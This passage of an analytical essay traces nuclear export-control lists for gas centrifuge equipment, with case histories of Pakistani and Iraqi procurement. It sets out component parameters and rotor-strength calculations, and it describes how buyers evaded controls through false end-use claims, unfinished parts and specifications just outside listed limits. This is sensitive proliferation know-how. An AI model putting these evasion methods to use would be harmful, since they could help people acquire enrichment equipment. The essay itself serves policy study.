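| Rotor tube | Wall 12 mm or less, diameter 75 to 400 mm | Rotor materials | EDP phrase |
| Ring or bellows | For bellows, wall 3 mm or less, diameter 75 to 400 mm | For bellows, rotor materials | The fold in a bellows; for a ring, the EDP phrase |
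| Baffle | Diameter 75 to 400 mm | Rotor materials | EDP phrase |
| End cap | Diameter 75 to 400 mm | Rotor materials | EDP phrase, and any fittings for a bearing or motor |
| Lower bearing and damper | None | Normally a hardened steel pivot | Shape of the pivot and cup |
| Molecular pump | Typical dimensions only | None | Spiral grooves on the inside |
| Motor stator (the fixed part of the motor) | 600 to 2,000 hertz, 50 to 1,000 volt-amperes | Layered iron core | High-frequency operation in a vacuum |
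| Housing | Wall up to 30 mm, ends square to the axis within 0.05 degrees | Resists uranium hexafluoride | EDP phrase |
| Scoop | Bore up to 12 mm | Resists uranium hexafluoride | EDP phrase, and the use for drawing off gas |
| Frequency changer | 600 to 2,000 hertz, frequency control better than 0.1 percent, distortion under 2 percent, efficiency over 80 percent | None | EDP phrase, and the measurements |

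The table leaves out the entry for magnetic bearings, which governments argued over after a Chinese sale to Pakistan in 1995. It has no row for valves because the centrifuge section of 2000 did not list any.

A complete machine is the easiest item to identify. According to the introductory note, an enrichment centrifuge differs from other centrifuges in having a baffle that spins inside the rotor and a fixed set of tubes with at least three separate channels, two of them leading to scoops. An inspector who can look inside the casing can therefore recognize the machine without knowing who ordered it. The entry for complete rotor assemblies does not repeat the EDP phrase, which would add little there.

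The parts are harder to identify on their own. Inside a rotor, a baffle separates the main part of the tube from the chamber where the scoops draw off gas. Outside the rotor, it is a disc of strong metal, and only the EDP phrase in the entry distinguishes it from other discs of the same size. A bellows, which forms a flexible joint between two rotor tubes, is easier to recognize. It is a very short, thin-walled cylinder with a fold, and few other products combine that shape with maraging steel.

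The entry for molecular pumps, which help keep a vacuum around the rotor, gives an internal diameter of 75 to 400 millimeters and a wall at least 10 millimeters thick. These figures follow the words "typical dimensions", so they describe the usual pump and don't limit the control. A pump with an internal diameter of 60 millimeters could still be especially designed or prepared.

Uranium hexafluoride (UF6) corrodes many materials, so the housings, scoops, pipes and feed systems all have to resist it. This requirement excludes very little, because the listed resistant materials are stainless steel, aluminum, aluminum alloys, nickel, and alloys with at least 60 percent nickel. The stainless steel pipes in a dairy, for example, would meet it. An official still has to find out whether someone made a given pipe to carry UF6.

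The entry for mass spectrometers, instruments that measure the isotopes in a gas sample, makes better use of the chemistry. A listed instrument must be EDP for taking samples directly from a UF6 stream and have four technical features. One is the ability to separate masses one unit apart above 320 atomic mass units, which the instrument needs because a UF6 molecule weighs about 350 units. Another is an ion source made of, or lined or plated with, particular nickel-rich metals. An ordinary laboratory instrument might have one of these features by chance but is less likely to have all four.

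The requirements for frequency changers follow less closely from the job the equipment does. To be controlled, a changer must be EDP for supplying the motor stators on the list, so the exporter has to know about the motor too. The range of 600 to 2,000 hertz suits narrow rotors, such as the 100-millimeter tube that reaches 300 meters per second at about 955 turns per second. But a tube 400 millimeters across, the widest in the rotor entry, reaches that speed at only 239 turns per second. If its motor turns once for each cycle of the current, it needs only 239 hertz, so it can run on a changer that the entry does not cover.

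The strength limits do not follow a single standard of performance either. The ratio of strength to weight limits a rotor's speed, and engineers can express it as the length of material that could hang from one end without breaking. The minimum works out to about 17 kilometers for aluminum, using the density given earlier, and about 26 for maraging steel. The list sets the minimum for fiber at 300 kilometers. A fiber rated at 200 kilometers falls short of that, yet a rotor wound from it would have about six times the minimum ratio for aluminum, even if half the rotor's weight were resin, which adds little strength. The limits seem to describe the materials that centrifuge builders used, rather than every material that would work.

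In 2000 a buyer could have avoided the material condition by specifying a steel slightly weaker than the minimum of 2.05 gigapascals. A rotor's maximum speed varies with the square root of its material's strength, so a steel of 1.95 gigapascals lowers that speed by only 2.5 percent. The Zangger Committee and the NSG try to keep their lists close to each other, and the committee's current list sets the minimum at 1.95. It also covers frequency changers that operate at 600 hertz or more and are steady to within 0.2 percent, whereas the 2000 text had an upper limit of 2,000 hertz and required control better than 0.1 percent. The minimum for aluminum is still 0.46 gigapascals.

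The NSG's history calls the trigger list "illustrative" and the dual-use list "definitive", so a government could decide that a tube with a 13-millimeter wall is EDP even though the rotor-tube entry stops at 12. This makes the trigger list harder to evade, but an exporter whose tube falls just outside the limits cannot be sure it is uncontrolled.

### A film roller and a rotor tube

Suppose a company makes rollers for machines that wind plastic film. The film turns the rollers, so they must be light enough not to stretch it when the machine speeds up. One roller is made from an aluminum alloy with a strength of 0.55 gigapascals, and is 150 millimeters across with a 3-millimeter wall. A customer orders tubes of the same alloy and diameter, but with a 1-millimeter wall, to use as centrifuge rotors.

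Both tubes have walls under 12 millimeters thick, diameters between 75 and 400 millimeters, and an alloy stronger than 0.46 gigapascals, so both fall within the limits of 2000. Those limits exclude a similar roller made of mild steel, one made of a common structural aluminum at about 0.3 gigapascals, and one 500 millimeters across. Many ordinary manufacturers therefore never have to think about centrifuges, but this company can't use the limits to distinguish its two orders. Its decision depends on the words "especially designed or prepared".

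If the entry covered only walls up to 2 millimeters thick, it would include the second tube and exclude the roller. But the second customer could then order tubes with 3-millimeter walls and machine them down at home. The 12-millimeter limit covers many such unfinished tubes, but it also covers a larger number of ordinary tubes.

The company's files may settle the question. A drawing for a roller would show seats for a shaft and perhaps a rubber coating to grip the film. A drawing for a rotor might show seats for end caps, a ledge for a baffle and a requirement for near-perfect balance. The order may also specify inspections that no film manufacturer would pay for. If the company has sold the same tube to packaging firms for ten years, it probably did not design the tube for centrifuges. If it thinned the wall of that stock tube for the second customer, the word "prepared" probably applies.

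A careful buyer can remove most of this evidence by ordering plain tubes with the roller's 3-millimeter wall and finishing them in its own workshop. The company may then fill two orders for identical tubes, one for rollers and one for rotors. An official can tell the orders apart only by investigating the buyers, which turns the design test into an end-use test.

The wording also leaves open whose purpose counts. Suppose the second customer chose the diameter to suit a centrifuge but told the company that it wanted rollers. If the maker's purpose counts, the tube is not EDP. That reading is fairer to exporters, but it lets a buyer avoid the control by lying about what it wants. Counting the buyer's purpose instead would make the tube EDP, which is closer to what the control is for, but the company could then break the rule without any means of knowing.

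### Who decides, and on what evidence

As with the Zangger Committee's list, each government decides for itself, and the NSG makes no collective decisions on license applications. In practice the exporter often makes the first judgment, since officials may never see an order that the company believes needs no license.

The lists give exporters hints but no procedure for weighing them. Besides quantity, one hint is normal trade practice. A 1995 note on the internal parts of reactors explains that the reactor's supplier normally provides them, because its guarantees and liability depend on them, and that a separate sale would be unusual. An order for such parts from someone else therefore deserves attention. The Zangger Committee removed infrared analyzers from its list, which suggests that a wide market for other uses counts against calling an item EDP. The centrifuge entries have no equivalent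 of the nuclear certificate that determines whether a reactor pump is EDP.

Under a general note at the head of the trigger list, the transfer of component parts should not defeat the controls. In 1995 the supplier governments promised to "continue to seek a workable definition for component parts", and the promise was still in the 2000 text. A tube becomes a rotor through a series of steps, from rough casting to finished cylinder, and without a definition each government decides at which step control begins.

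An exporter also has a commercial reason to conclude that an item is not EDP. The supplier's government needs formal assurances from the buyer's government before it licenses a trigger-list export. The UK government's *Export of nuclear equipment material and technology trigger list requirements* warns that some assurances take weeks and a small share of cases take more than a year. The UK may also need consent from the country where the goods originated. A roller manufacturer avoids this wait if it classifies its tubes as ordinary goods, so it has an incentive to settle doubtful cases in its own favor. The governments that met under Zangger had feared that their counterparts would do the same.

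The classification also affects what inspectors learn. Under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access than ordinary safeguards do, states report their exports of listed EDP equipment to the agency. The NSG's 2016 guidelines generally require buyers of enrichment equipment to have such a protocol. If the exporting state decides that a shipment of tubes is not EDP, the protocol's export rule does not require it to report them, and the agency loses an early sign that someone may be building centrifuges.

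## Pakistan's purchases in Europe in the 1970s and the parts the list did not name

When Pakistan began buying parts for an enrichment plant in the mid-1970s, the trigger lists had none of the detailed centrifuge entries they had in 2000. Pakistan was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its plant had no safeguards, so the treaty barred member states from selling Pakistan EDP equipment. Each government had to decide for itself whether a valve, a tube or a power supply counted as EDP.

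Pakistan's centrifuge designs came from the Netherlands. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked there from 1972 to 1975 for a subcontractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. He stole Urenco's plans, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010), a collection of declassified US documents. Pakistani buyers then ordered many of the parts openly from European firms.

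### Frequency inverters from Britain

Inverter is another name for a frequency changer, the device that powers a centrifuge's motor. In 1976 the British government learned that Pakistan wanted to buy inverters from Emerson Electrical Industrial Controls, supposedly for an ordnance factory in Rawalpindi. Officials suspected the inverters were for centrifuges, but found no British law that would let them stop the export. In early 1978 Emerson received a second inquiry, and the new specification made technical experts in London more suspicious.

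The British embassy in Washington asked whether the US government thought the Nuclear Suppliers Group's trigger list covered inverters. Locke, the State Department official who took the question, agreed that they might fall "within the spirit if not the letter" of the list if the British were right about their end use (*UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan*, 1978). That condition is an end-use test, unlike the design test in the EDP phrase.

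According to a press report summarized in *Page 130 from FCO 372113* (2023), part of an online archive of Foreign Office files, Emerson refused to abandon a £1.25 million contract for 12 large inverters. In *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023), also a summary, the company argues that the patented features of the design were not specific to centrifuges. It adds that Pakistan already had similar inverters from an earlier contract, along with trained engineers and enough information to have an ordinary electronics firm make more. The company also says that canceling the order would lead to job losses and could expose it to a claim for damages. A letter summarized in *Page 159 from FCO 372113* (2023) also objected to export controls because inverters had many industrial uses and several other countries made them, so a British refusal might only delay Pakistan.

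Pakistan's embassy said the inverters were for a textile mill. Frank Allaun, the Labour member of Parliament who had raised the matter, disputed this in an interview for a German television report by Ernst Martin. He said the inverters ran at a frequency that Britain's atomic energy authority used and that did not suit textile mills. India's foreign minister, who had no reason to protect Pakistan, told the Rajya Sabha (1978), the upper house of the Indian parliament, that variable-frequency inverters were used to make synthetic fibers as well as in centrifuges. Allaun and the minister could both have been right, since inverters of this type had textile uses even if the ones Pakistan ordered did not.

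Britain first tried a design test. In July 1978 the energy secretary, Tony Benn, told Parliament that equipment "specially designed" for a centrifuge installation now needed a license, though it had not when TEAM, a German company, bought inverters for Pakistan. His answer is in Parliament's official record, Hansard, as *HC Deb 21 July 1978 vol 954 cc454-5W* (1978). The next month more Emerson equipment left for Pakistan. The government described it as a common power supply for industrial and commercial use, according to *Page 9 from FCO 372113* (2023). Allaun later said this shipment had proved relevant to the weapons program. The minister who answered him, in Hansard's *HC Deb 09 July 1979 vol 970 c39W* (1979), said only that he could not account for the previous government's decision.

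On 9 November 1978 Britain added a parameter test. Exporting any inverter with a multi-phase output of 600 to 2,000 hertz now required a license, whatever the destination, as the same minister explained in Hansard's *HC Deb 11 July 1979 vol 970 c200W* (1979). Emerson's point about its patents no longer mattered, because anyone could tell whether an inverter was controlled by measuring its output. Fiber manufacturers abroad had to wait for a license too, but the government could grant theirs and refuse Pakistan's. The rule also had a diplomatic advantage, because Britain could tell Pakistan about a general control on frequency changers without mentioning any specific suspicions, as officials recommended in *Pages 59-62 from FCO 372113* (2023).

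The National Security Archive concludes that Britain acted too late and that Pakistan soon learned to copy and manufacture inverters. Emerson had predicted this, although its own earlier sales had probably given Pakistan something to copy. The control did change Emerson's behavior. When another Pakistani order seemed possible in 1980, the company told the Department of Energy, according to *Pages 8-9 from FCO 961107 Nuclear Power Matters in Pakistan 1980* (2023).

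### Steel tubes from the Netherlands

Van Doorne's Transmissie, a Tilburg company that was developing a vehicle transmission, sold Pakistan tubes of maraging steel, a rotor material. *Project Butter Factory* (Slijper, 2007), a study of Khan's Dutch suppliers, reports that the company exported 6,200 tubes between November 1976 and September 1979, when customs officers at Schiphol airport held back another 300. Dutch officials investigated Khan's activities that year. Parliament received an edited version of their findings in February 1980, and the government released the original, the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)*, in 2005.

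The edited version did not name the supplier, but a law student in Tilburg named it in his university's newspaper. *The Khan Affair* (1980), a cable from the U.S. Embassy in The Hague to Washington, reports the argument that followed. The firm's manager called the products "very common tubes" that a customer could order anywhere, and said the company had realized it needed a license only when customs returned a shipment. The economics ministry said it had warned the firm orally and in writing, but one of its officials acknowledged to the Americans that steel tubing did not generally need a license. The ministry expected traders to recognize when goods might have a nuclear use and to apply for a license themselves.

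The case reached court in 1984. Slijper writes that several people explained that the tubes met centrifuge specifications, and that the firm's managers were convinced Pakistan would use them in centrifuges. The company still escaped punishment because the court found no proof that anyone had developed the tubes specifically for centrifuges. It treated their likely use as a separate question. Under a design test, then, a seller could know what the buyer intended and still be within the law.

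A more determined prosecution might have done better. A senior foreign ministry official complained in a secret memo that the prosecutor had apparently passed up an appeal on purpose. The economics ministry was also in a weak position, because it had known about the deal from the start.

The tubes needed further work after they left Tilburg. In February 1979 two employees of Urenco's Dutch branch visited Calorstat, a French company, and saw tubes sent from the Netherlands to have a groove cut on the inside. Slijper thinks the tubes probably came from Van Doorne. Because another company cut the groove, the Dutch firm's product was plainer, as in the earlier example of the film roller.

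### The dispute over Swiss valves

Two Swiss firms supplied equipment for handling the gas. VAT made vacuum valves, which control the flow of gas between sections of a plant's piping. CORA Engineering delivered a complete installation for feeding UF6 gas into the enrichment plant.

In 1979 Britain and the United States asked the Swiss government to stop VAT's sale. Von Arx, an official at the Federal Political Department (the foreign ministry), replied that the government had no legal basis for doing so, according to *Page 18 from FCO 96949* (2023), a summary of a secret British telegram. Swiss regulations followed the Nuclear Suppliers Group's trigger list, which named gas centrifuge assemblies but none of their parts. The government would try to talk VAT out of the sale but could do nothing more.

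Von Arx also complained that when the suppliers drew up the list, Britain, the United States and others had rejected a Swiss suggestion to name each component specific to the production of nuclear weapons. If they had accepted it, he said, Switzerland could have stopped the valve exports. He added that even if the group now expanded the list, Switzerland would need many months to amend its regulations.

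The State Department set out the American view in its *Paper on Activities by Swiss Firms* (1980), which the US embassy in Bern was to pass on. According to the paper, the United States had told the Swiss in August 1979 that CORA was the main contractor for Pakistan's enrichment program and was supplying equipment "specially designed and prepared" for the plant. That phrase nearly matches the treaty's "especially designed or prepared". The paper also calls VAT's valves "specially made".

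The treaty supports a legal argument that the valves could be covered, though the paper does not set one out. Switzerland had ratified the treaty in 1977, and Article III.2 covers all equipment that is EDP for producing special fissionable material, whether or not a committee has named it. A valve from VAT's ordinary catalog would not become EDP just because the customer ran an enrichment plant. But if VAT made or altered a valve to meet that plant's requirements, it "prepared" the valve in the ordinary sense of the word. The suppliers' guidelines also let any government control items that the list omits, so they did not prevent Switzerland from stopping the sale.

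The Swiss position rested on national law. A treaty binds states, so companies need a domestic rule specifying in advance what they may not sell. A Swiss manufacturer who read that the government controlled centrifuge assemblies could reasonably conclude that it did not control parts. If von Arx remembered the negotiations correctly, the suppliers had considered naming the parts and decided against it, which makes it harder to claim that everyone understood the parts to be included. Switzerland's position was also consistent with its 1977 objection to listing heavy water plants, since in both cases it wanted controls to cover only what governments had explicitly agreed.

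However, this reading had the absurd result that a Swiss firm could legally ship every part of a centrifuge in separate crates, and would need a license only if it assembled them first. The American reading avoids this, but someone would have to determine for each order whether the valve was especially designed or prepared. The State Department's paper gives no specification that would settle this for VAT's valves.

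The American evidence about CORA is better. The Americans had told the Swiss that governments with their own centrifuge programs classified some of the components and equipment as secret. A government has little reason to classify ordinary industrial equipment, so this suggests a specialized design. A complete UF6 feed installation also has few possible customers, while many laboratories and factories buy vacuum valves. The American reading of the treaty's wording is therefore strong in CORA's case and uncertain in VAT's. The Dutch ruling of 1984 supports the Swiss on the practical question, since it suggests that a prosecutor who relied on purpose alone could easily have lost.

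The United States then turned to pressuring Switzerland. A Swiss government memo of 1 May 1979, cataloged in the Dodis database of Swiss diplomatic documents as *Problemkreis Pakistan*, records that the Americans were prepared to use economic measures. The federal energy office regarded this as blackmail, but it also called certain firms' exports irresponsible. By October, Swiss officials were telling the Americans that Switzerland was taking steps to prohibit its firms from supplying Pakistan's nuclear programs. VAT said that it had delivered its last special valves in September and would accept no more orders.

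The State Department had "reason to believe" that CORA, and possibly VAT or people associated with the two firms, had supplied valves as late as May 1980 and signed contracts worth several million dollars. It also suspected that an unidentified Swiss company had helped to provide 500 rotors. The paper does not include the intelligence behind these claims. If they are correct, Swiss valves kept reaching the plant despite persuasion and promises.

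### What the 1984 clarification settled

Britain had asked other suppliers to adopt its control on inverters. In November 1978 it warned them of a "potentially serious loophole" for items that were not specifically nuclear, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Phase of Campaign Brought U.S.-Pakistani Relations to Their "Lowest Ebb"* (2011). Sweden worried that goods the trigger list did not name would be difficult to control. A West German diplomat thought his country's controls were more than adequate, although Pakistan had already bought significant dual-use technology there.

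Without an agreed list of such goods, the United States protested individual sales. By August 1981 it had sent foreign governments about 300 formal requests to stop nuclear-related exports to Pakistan. A US official judged the campaign relatively successful against Pakistan's enrichment program. One of his examples was the supply of centrifuge bellows from France, which the requests stopped only after 1,000 bellows had gone through.

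The Zangger Committee changed its list in February 1984. Fifteen governments sent the letters published in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Members Regarding Export of Nuclear Material* (1984). They included Britain, the United States and the Netherlands, but not Switzerland, which had also stayed out of the earlier letters. In the letters, the governments gave "considerable changes in nuclear technology" as the reason and did not mention Pakistan. They specified that the centrifuge items on the list include "assemblies and components especially designed or prepared for use in gas centrifuges", as well as auxiliary equipment for the plant.

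This answered von Arx's main point, because a government could no longer say that the list covered only assemblies. The table compares the four purchases with the new text.

| Purchase | Matching entry in 1984 | What a seller could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Emerson's inverters | Frequency changers with an output of 600 to 2,000 hertz and three other measured properties | Whether anyone designed or prepared them for centrifuge motors |
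| Van Doorne's tubes | Rotor tubes, with limits on material, diameter and wall thickness | Whether anyone designed or prepared them as rotors |
| CORA's feed installation | Systems that feed UF6 to the cascades, including units that deliver 1 kilogram an hour or more | Very little |
| VAT's valves | None | Whether the list covers valves at all |

The first two rows show how much the EDP phrase still mattered. The entry for frequency changers uses the same range as Britain's 1978 order, but it covers only equipment "especially designed or prepared" to supply the motors described elsewhere in the list. Emerson could have repeated its argument that nothing in its design was specific to centrifuges. It could not have used that argument under Britain's own rule, as the minister described it in Parliament. Van Doorne could likewise have kept calling its tubes common. The measurements would have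 made it harder for the company to claim it had never thought about a license, but they would not have supplied the proof of purpose that the Dutch court found missing.

Valves are the strangest omission. The introductory note to the section on auxiliary equipment describes the listed items as ones that touch the UF6 or directly control the centrifuges and the passage of gas between them. A valve in the piping touches the UF6 and controls its passage. A government that wanted to control valves could have cited this note, the word "includes", or its right to control unlisted items. But an official whose national law required a named item would have found no entry for valves, as von Arx did in 1979.

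The Zangger Committee added valves especially designed or prepared for gas centrifuge enrichment plants to its list in February 2008, nearly three decades after his complaint. Officials now know that a valve can be EDP, but they still have to decide whether a particular vacuum valve is.

### Buying what the list leaves out

A buyer can also use a published list to see which purchases need no license. Henk Slebos, a Dutch engineer who had studied with Khan, supplied Pakistan's program for decades. Slijper quotes him as saying that he delivered goods ranging from electronics to construction materials, including "all kinds of things that were not forbidden to deal in". The Dutch economics ministry's minutes of a 1985 meeting with Slebos and his lawyer recorded that only goods on the list of strategic goods required a license.

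Later that year Slebos applied for a permit to export 10,000 steel balls, which he described as bicycle parts. They were 4 millimeters across, the size Urenco's Dutch branch used in its centrifuges. The 1984 entry for the lower bearing describes a pivot and cup, which does not match a loose ball. In early 1986 the ministry proposed to control steel balls between 2 and 6 millimeters across that met a certain precision standard. For reasons Slijper could not discover, the next change to the export regulations left them out. Such a rule might have covered many ordinary ball bearings, and officials could have kept adding parts such as springs, seals and screws indefinitely.

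Keeping the list vague would have hidden little from Pakistan, though, because Khan had the drawings and knew which parts he needed. His suppliers could learn from the list only which of those parts they could buy openly. Once a part was named, they had to find another route, which took time and carried some risk. After the Khan case became public in 1979, the Dutch ministry largely closed the legal route for Pakistan's purchasing agency, and Slijper thinks this made middlemen such as Slebos more important. In 1983 customs officers caught Slebos exporting an oscilloscope without the required license. An appeals court gave him a suspended sentence and a fine of 20,000 guilders, which was a light penalty but heavier than any imposed for the 6,200 tubes.

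Governments also responded by extending controls to smaller parts. Britain applied its inverter controls to parts, components and sub-assemblies in 1979, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 02 July 1979 vol 969 c431W* (1979). This made it harder to buy an inverter in pieces. But if an inverter is broken down far enough, the pieces are ordinary electronic components, and no description of them will show a nuclear purpose.

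For such goods a government has to look at the buyer, as Switzerland has since done with valves. Swissinfo's *Swiss block sale over concern about Pakistani nuclear programme* reports that the country's economic affairs agency refused a license for valves worth about 77,000 francs because it had information that the industrial plant named as the buyer would pass them on to an organization in Pakistan's nuclear weapons program. The agency did not suspect the exporter of breaking any rules. It could refuse the license whether or not the valves were especially designed for enrichment, but only because someone had found out where they were going.

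## Iraq's purchases before 1991 and the list of dual-use goods that followed

Iraq, unlike Pakistan, belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had accepted safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material, so it formally met the treaty's condition for buying EDP equipment. But it could not order such equipment openly because its enrichment program was secret. An official reviewing an application to send Iraq a centrifuge rotor could have asked which declared plant it was for, and Iraq had no declared enrichment plant.

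The published lists also influenced which technology Iraq chose. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in June 1981, Iraqi scientists compared several ways to enrich uranium and preferred electromagnetic separation, in which large magnets bend beams of heavier and lighter uranium ions by different amounts. Albright (1997) reports in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* that one advantage they saw was that the main equipment was not on international export control lists. Gaseous diffusion required many controlled items. The Zangger Committee added its detailed entries for electromagnetic equipment only in 1994.

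Iraq began work on centrifuges in August 1987. Its declared goal was a plant of 1,000 machines that would make 10 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year. A year later Bruno Stemmler, a centrifuge expert at the German firm MAN, brought classified drawings to Baghdad. Iraq could then plan to make its own centrifuges, so it mainly needed to import tools and metal.

Some of Iraq's purchases were plainly on the trigger list. Karl Heinz Schaab, another German centrifuge expert, supplied about 40 carbon-fiber rotors, and a finished rotor is clearly EDP. Most of the other purchases were harder to classify.

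### Machine tools

H+H Metalform, a German firm in which Iraq secretly held half the shares, made flow-forming machines. These machines press rollers against a short, thick tube on a spinning core, squeezing the metal into a longer tube with a thin, even wall. Such tubes serve as rocket casings and centrifuge rotors.

In December 1988 H+H agreed to sell a machine called the DV 380, with related equipment, to Iraq's centrifuge program for 6.3 million Deutsche Marks. *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology* describes the sale. The paper is one of a set of case studies on exportcontrols.info by the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group that Albright heads. The studies draw on trial evidence and on interviews with Iraqi scientists and their suppliers, who sometimes disagree. A senior Iraqi said he approached H+H for help with centrifuges, but Dietrich Hinze,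 a co-owner of the firm, denied that the request was so direct.

The trigger list did not cover the DV 380, regardless of what Hinze knew. Since 1984 the centrifuge entries had covered centrifuge components and auxiliary equipment for the plant, and a tool that makes rotors is neither. H+H had also developed its machines for other work. According to Hinze, it had delivered one to Brazil for making rocket parts, which it did very well, but when the Brazilians tried to make centrifuge rotors on it, they could not get the walls even enough. Hinze later said the rollers were not precise enough for centrifuge work. A seller could therefore argue honestly that the machine was not especially designed for centrifuges.

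In 1987 Iraq's missile program bought nine flow-forming machines from the German company H+H, mostly for making rocket casings. According to exportcontrols.info's *False End-User Statements*, H+H and Iraq invented a civilian use for the machines, making milk and oil separators. A milk separator is a kind of centrifuge, so a factory making them could plausibly want accurate round parts.

When H+H applied to export another machine that October, the German trade office replied that the export needed no license. The office would have refused if H+H had mentioned ballistic missiles, according to exportcontrols.info's *H+H Metalform*. In effect, the office applied an end-use test that relied on the exporter's own statement. It had fewer than 100 employees, none with expertise in missiles, to handle about 100,000 applications a year.

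In 1994 a German court sentenced Hinze and his partner, Peter Huetten, to between two and three years in prison for the missile exports. The court inferred from technical drawings that the men had known the exports' true purpose, although the Iraqis had never stated it. Prosecutors considered further charges over the centrifuge program but brought none.

### Steel and unfinished parts

Iraq bought 100 metric tons of maraging steel in 1989, half as tubes and the rest as shafts. A French dealer had offered to supply the steel but had trouble getting an export license, so he introduced the Iraqis to Muzhar Malik, a Pakistani middleman in Britain. Malik ordered the steel from Boehler, an Austrian company. The export needed no license because of loopholes in Austrian law. Even so, Boehler's officials and Malik reportedly called the metal "tool steel", according to exportcontrols.info. A former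 senior inspector said Boehler believed that Malik was buying for Pakistan.

A design test could not easily have covered this sale. The same steel is suitable for aircraft forgings, cannon and transmission shafts, and the work of turning plain tubes into rotors was to be done in Iraq, where the exporting government could no longer stop it.

The program bought its bearing parts in much the same way. Stemmler told the Iraqis that small balls and pins for dental drills would suit the bottom bearing of a centrifuge, and that the companies selling them were unlikely to be suspicious. Hinze and a senior Iraqi scientist spent about a week in Switzerland and bought about 1,000 sets. The balls were ordinary, like the ones Slebos had described as bicycle parts, and each still needed spiral grooves etched into it to pump oil through the bearing.

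### Forgings sold as car parts

In April 1990 an Iraqi front company ordered 1,000 steel forgings from SMB, a Swiss firm, supposedly for a car parts factory. A forging is a piece of metal pressed or hammered into roughly its final shape, ready for a machinist to finish. Iraqi centrifuge experts later said they had planned to make the forgings into end caps and baffles, according to exportcontrols.info's *SMB Schmiedemeccanica S.A*.

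The drawings fitted the cover story. Maurizio Zifferero, who then led the IAEA's inspection team for Iraq, said they looked like transmission gears and might have fooled someone who did not know centrifuges. But parts of the order were odd. SMB's director, Gianni Martinelli, wanted to refuse it because 1,000 pieces would not justify the cost of tooling. The Iraqis persuaded him by calling it a trial and promising a major order later. They also arranged for the steel to come from Germany, and Martinelli said SMB never checked its composition. A Urenco expert was surprised that the firm had not needed to know what it was forging.

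Whether the forgings were EDP depends, as with the film roller, on whose purpose counts. Martinelli's account implies that SMB thought it was making gears, while the buyer wanted centrifuge parts from the start. Even if the buyer's purpose counted, a government could have argued that an unfinished end cap was not yet a component.

In July 1990 SMB shipped 888 forgings, which German customs officials seized at Frankfurt airport after a tip. The Swiss government investigated SMB but dropped the case in 1992. The international control lists should have covered this grade of maraging steel, but a mistranslation of the specification from English into German left it uncontrolled in Switzerland and Germany. The design test was therefore only partly to blame. A parameter test had also failed, although a government can correct a wrong parameter more easily than it can resolve a dispute about an item's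 purpose.

The drawings for the forgings carried the numbers K1000/1 to K1000/5. Matrix Churchill, a British toolmaker under Iraqi control, had applied in November 1989 to export a lathe and related equipment for a project also called K1000. British intelligence suspected a link to weapons, but the licensing authorities decided in July 1990 that the equipment did not need a license. British authorities later concluded from another set of drawings that the project was meant to make centrifuge parts. The lathe and the forgings both had plausible civilian uses, and officials in each country assessed only part of the project.

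Iraq also got finished parts through negotiations to buy machine tools. It wanted components for 50 experimental centrifuges, and Albright reports that suppliers made some of them as demonstrations. A company buying an expensive machine may reasonably ask the seller to make sample parts on it. The design test could have worked here, because the seller had a drawing of the part, but only if someone at the company recognized what it showed.

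Export controls slowed Iraq down. Tighter rules kept it from getting all the parts for the 50 machines, although it got enough to run its research. After it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, a United Nations embargo stopped the remaining equipment for its centrifuge factory. The embargo was much easier to apply than a design test, because officials only needed to know that the goods were going to Iraq.

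### A second list

The NSG added its list of dual-use goods in 1992, after inspectors had begun to uncover the Iraqi program. Most entries define an item by its technical parameters. An exporter of a listed item needs a license even if nobody designed the item for nuclear work, and the government then assesses the buyer and the intended use.

Flow-forming machines show the difference. The IAEA's *Communications of 30 November 1995 Received from Certain Member States* (1996), an early edition of the list, covers such a machine if it has three or more rollers, including guiding rollers, and can be fitted with computer control according to the manufacturer's specification. A seller therefore cannot avoid the control by selling the machine without the computer. The table compares the two lists for a general-purpose machine that meets this description.

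| | Trigger list | Dual-use list |
|---|---|---|
| What the exporter must determine | Whether the machine is EDP for enriching uranium | Whether it has enough rollers and can take a computer control |
| Where the evidence is | Design files and the customer's order | The machine and its specification |
| Result | No license needed under this list | License needed |
| What the government then assesses | Nothing | Whether the machine suits the stated use, whether that use suits the buyer, and the risk of diversion |
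| What the buyer provides | Nothing | A statement of the use and location, and a promise not to use the machine or copies of it for nuclear explosives or in nuclear plants without safeguards |

Under these rules, a machine with three rollers would still have needed a license despite H+H's story about milk separators. Officials could have checked the story by asking why a dairy supplier needed such precise tubes and where the machine would be installed.

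The dual-use list would probably also have covered SMB's forgings. It includes maraging steel that can reach a tensile strength of 2.05 gigapascals, if any dimension of the piece exceeds 75 millimeters. The forgings were of grade 350 steel, nominally rated at about 2.4 gigapascals. Iraq's test rotor was about 143 millimeters across, calculated from its top speed of 60,000 revolutions a minute and wall speed of about 450 meters a second, so an end cap for it would be well over the size limit. The steel would have needed a license whether it was meant for a gear or an end cap, but someone would still have had to identify the steel, which SMB had not done.

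The NSG kept the phrase "especially designed or prepared" for core equipment and used the dual-use list to cover similar goods that fail the design test. For example, the 1996 dual-use list covers frequency changers that operate between 600 and 2,000 hertz and meet limits on power, distortion and stability. It exempts those "specially designed or prepared" for centrifuge motors, because the trigger list already covers them. If Emerson's inverters met the limits, its argument about their design could only have changed which list covered them, and the company would have needed a license either way.

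The dual-use list also covers bellows-sealed valves that are at least 5 millimeters in size and made of or lined with aluminum or a nickel-rich metal. Exporters therefore needed a license for them long before the Zangger Committee listed any such valves. A similar entry for strong aluminum tubes later mattered in the dispute over Iraq's purchases in 2001 and 2002.

Some dual-use entries still refer to an item's purpose. One covers mandrels "designed to form cylindrical rotors" with an inside diameter of 75 to 400 millimeters, and another covers equipment for assembling gas centrifuge rotors. Measurements alone would not easily distinguish these tools from ordinary workshop equipment.

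A buyer can also look for goods just outside the limits. H+H's first missile contracts with Iraq included a flow-forming machine with two rollers. The 1996 entry required at least three, counting guiding rollers, so it would have missed this machine unless it also had a guiding roller. ISIS's *Germany's Export Control Law in the New Millennium* describes buyers who seek an unlisted product and convert it at great expense. The NSG's later catch-all control can apply to such goods, but only if officials find out what the buyer intends.

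### The cost to harmless trade

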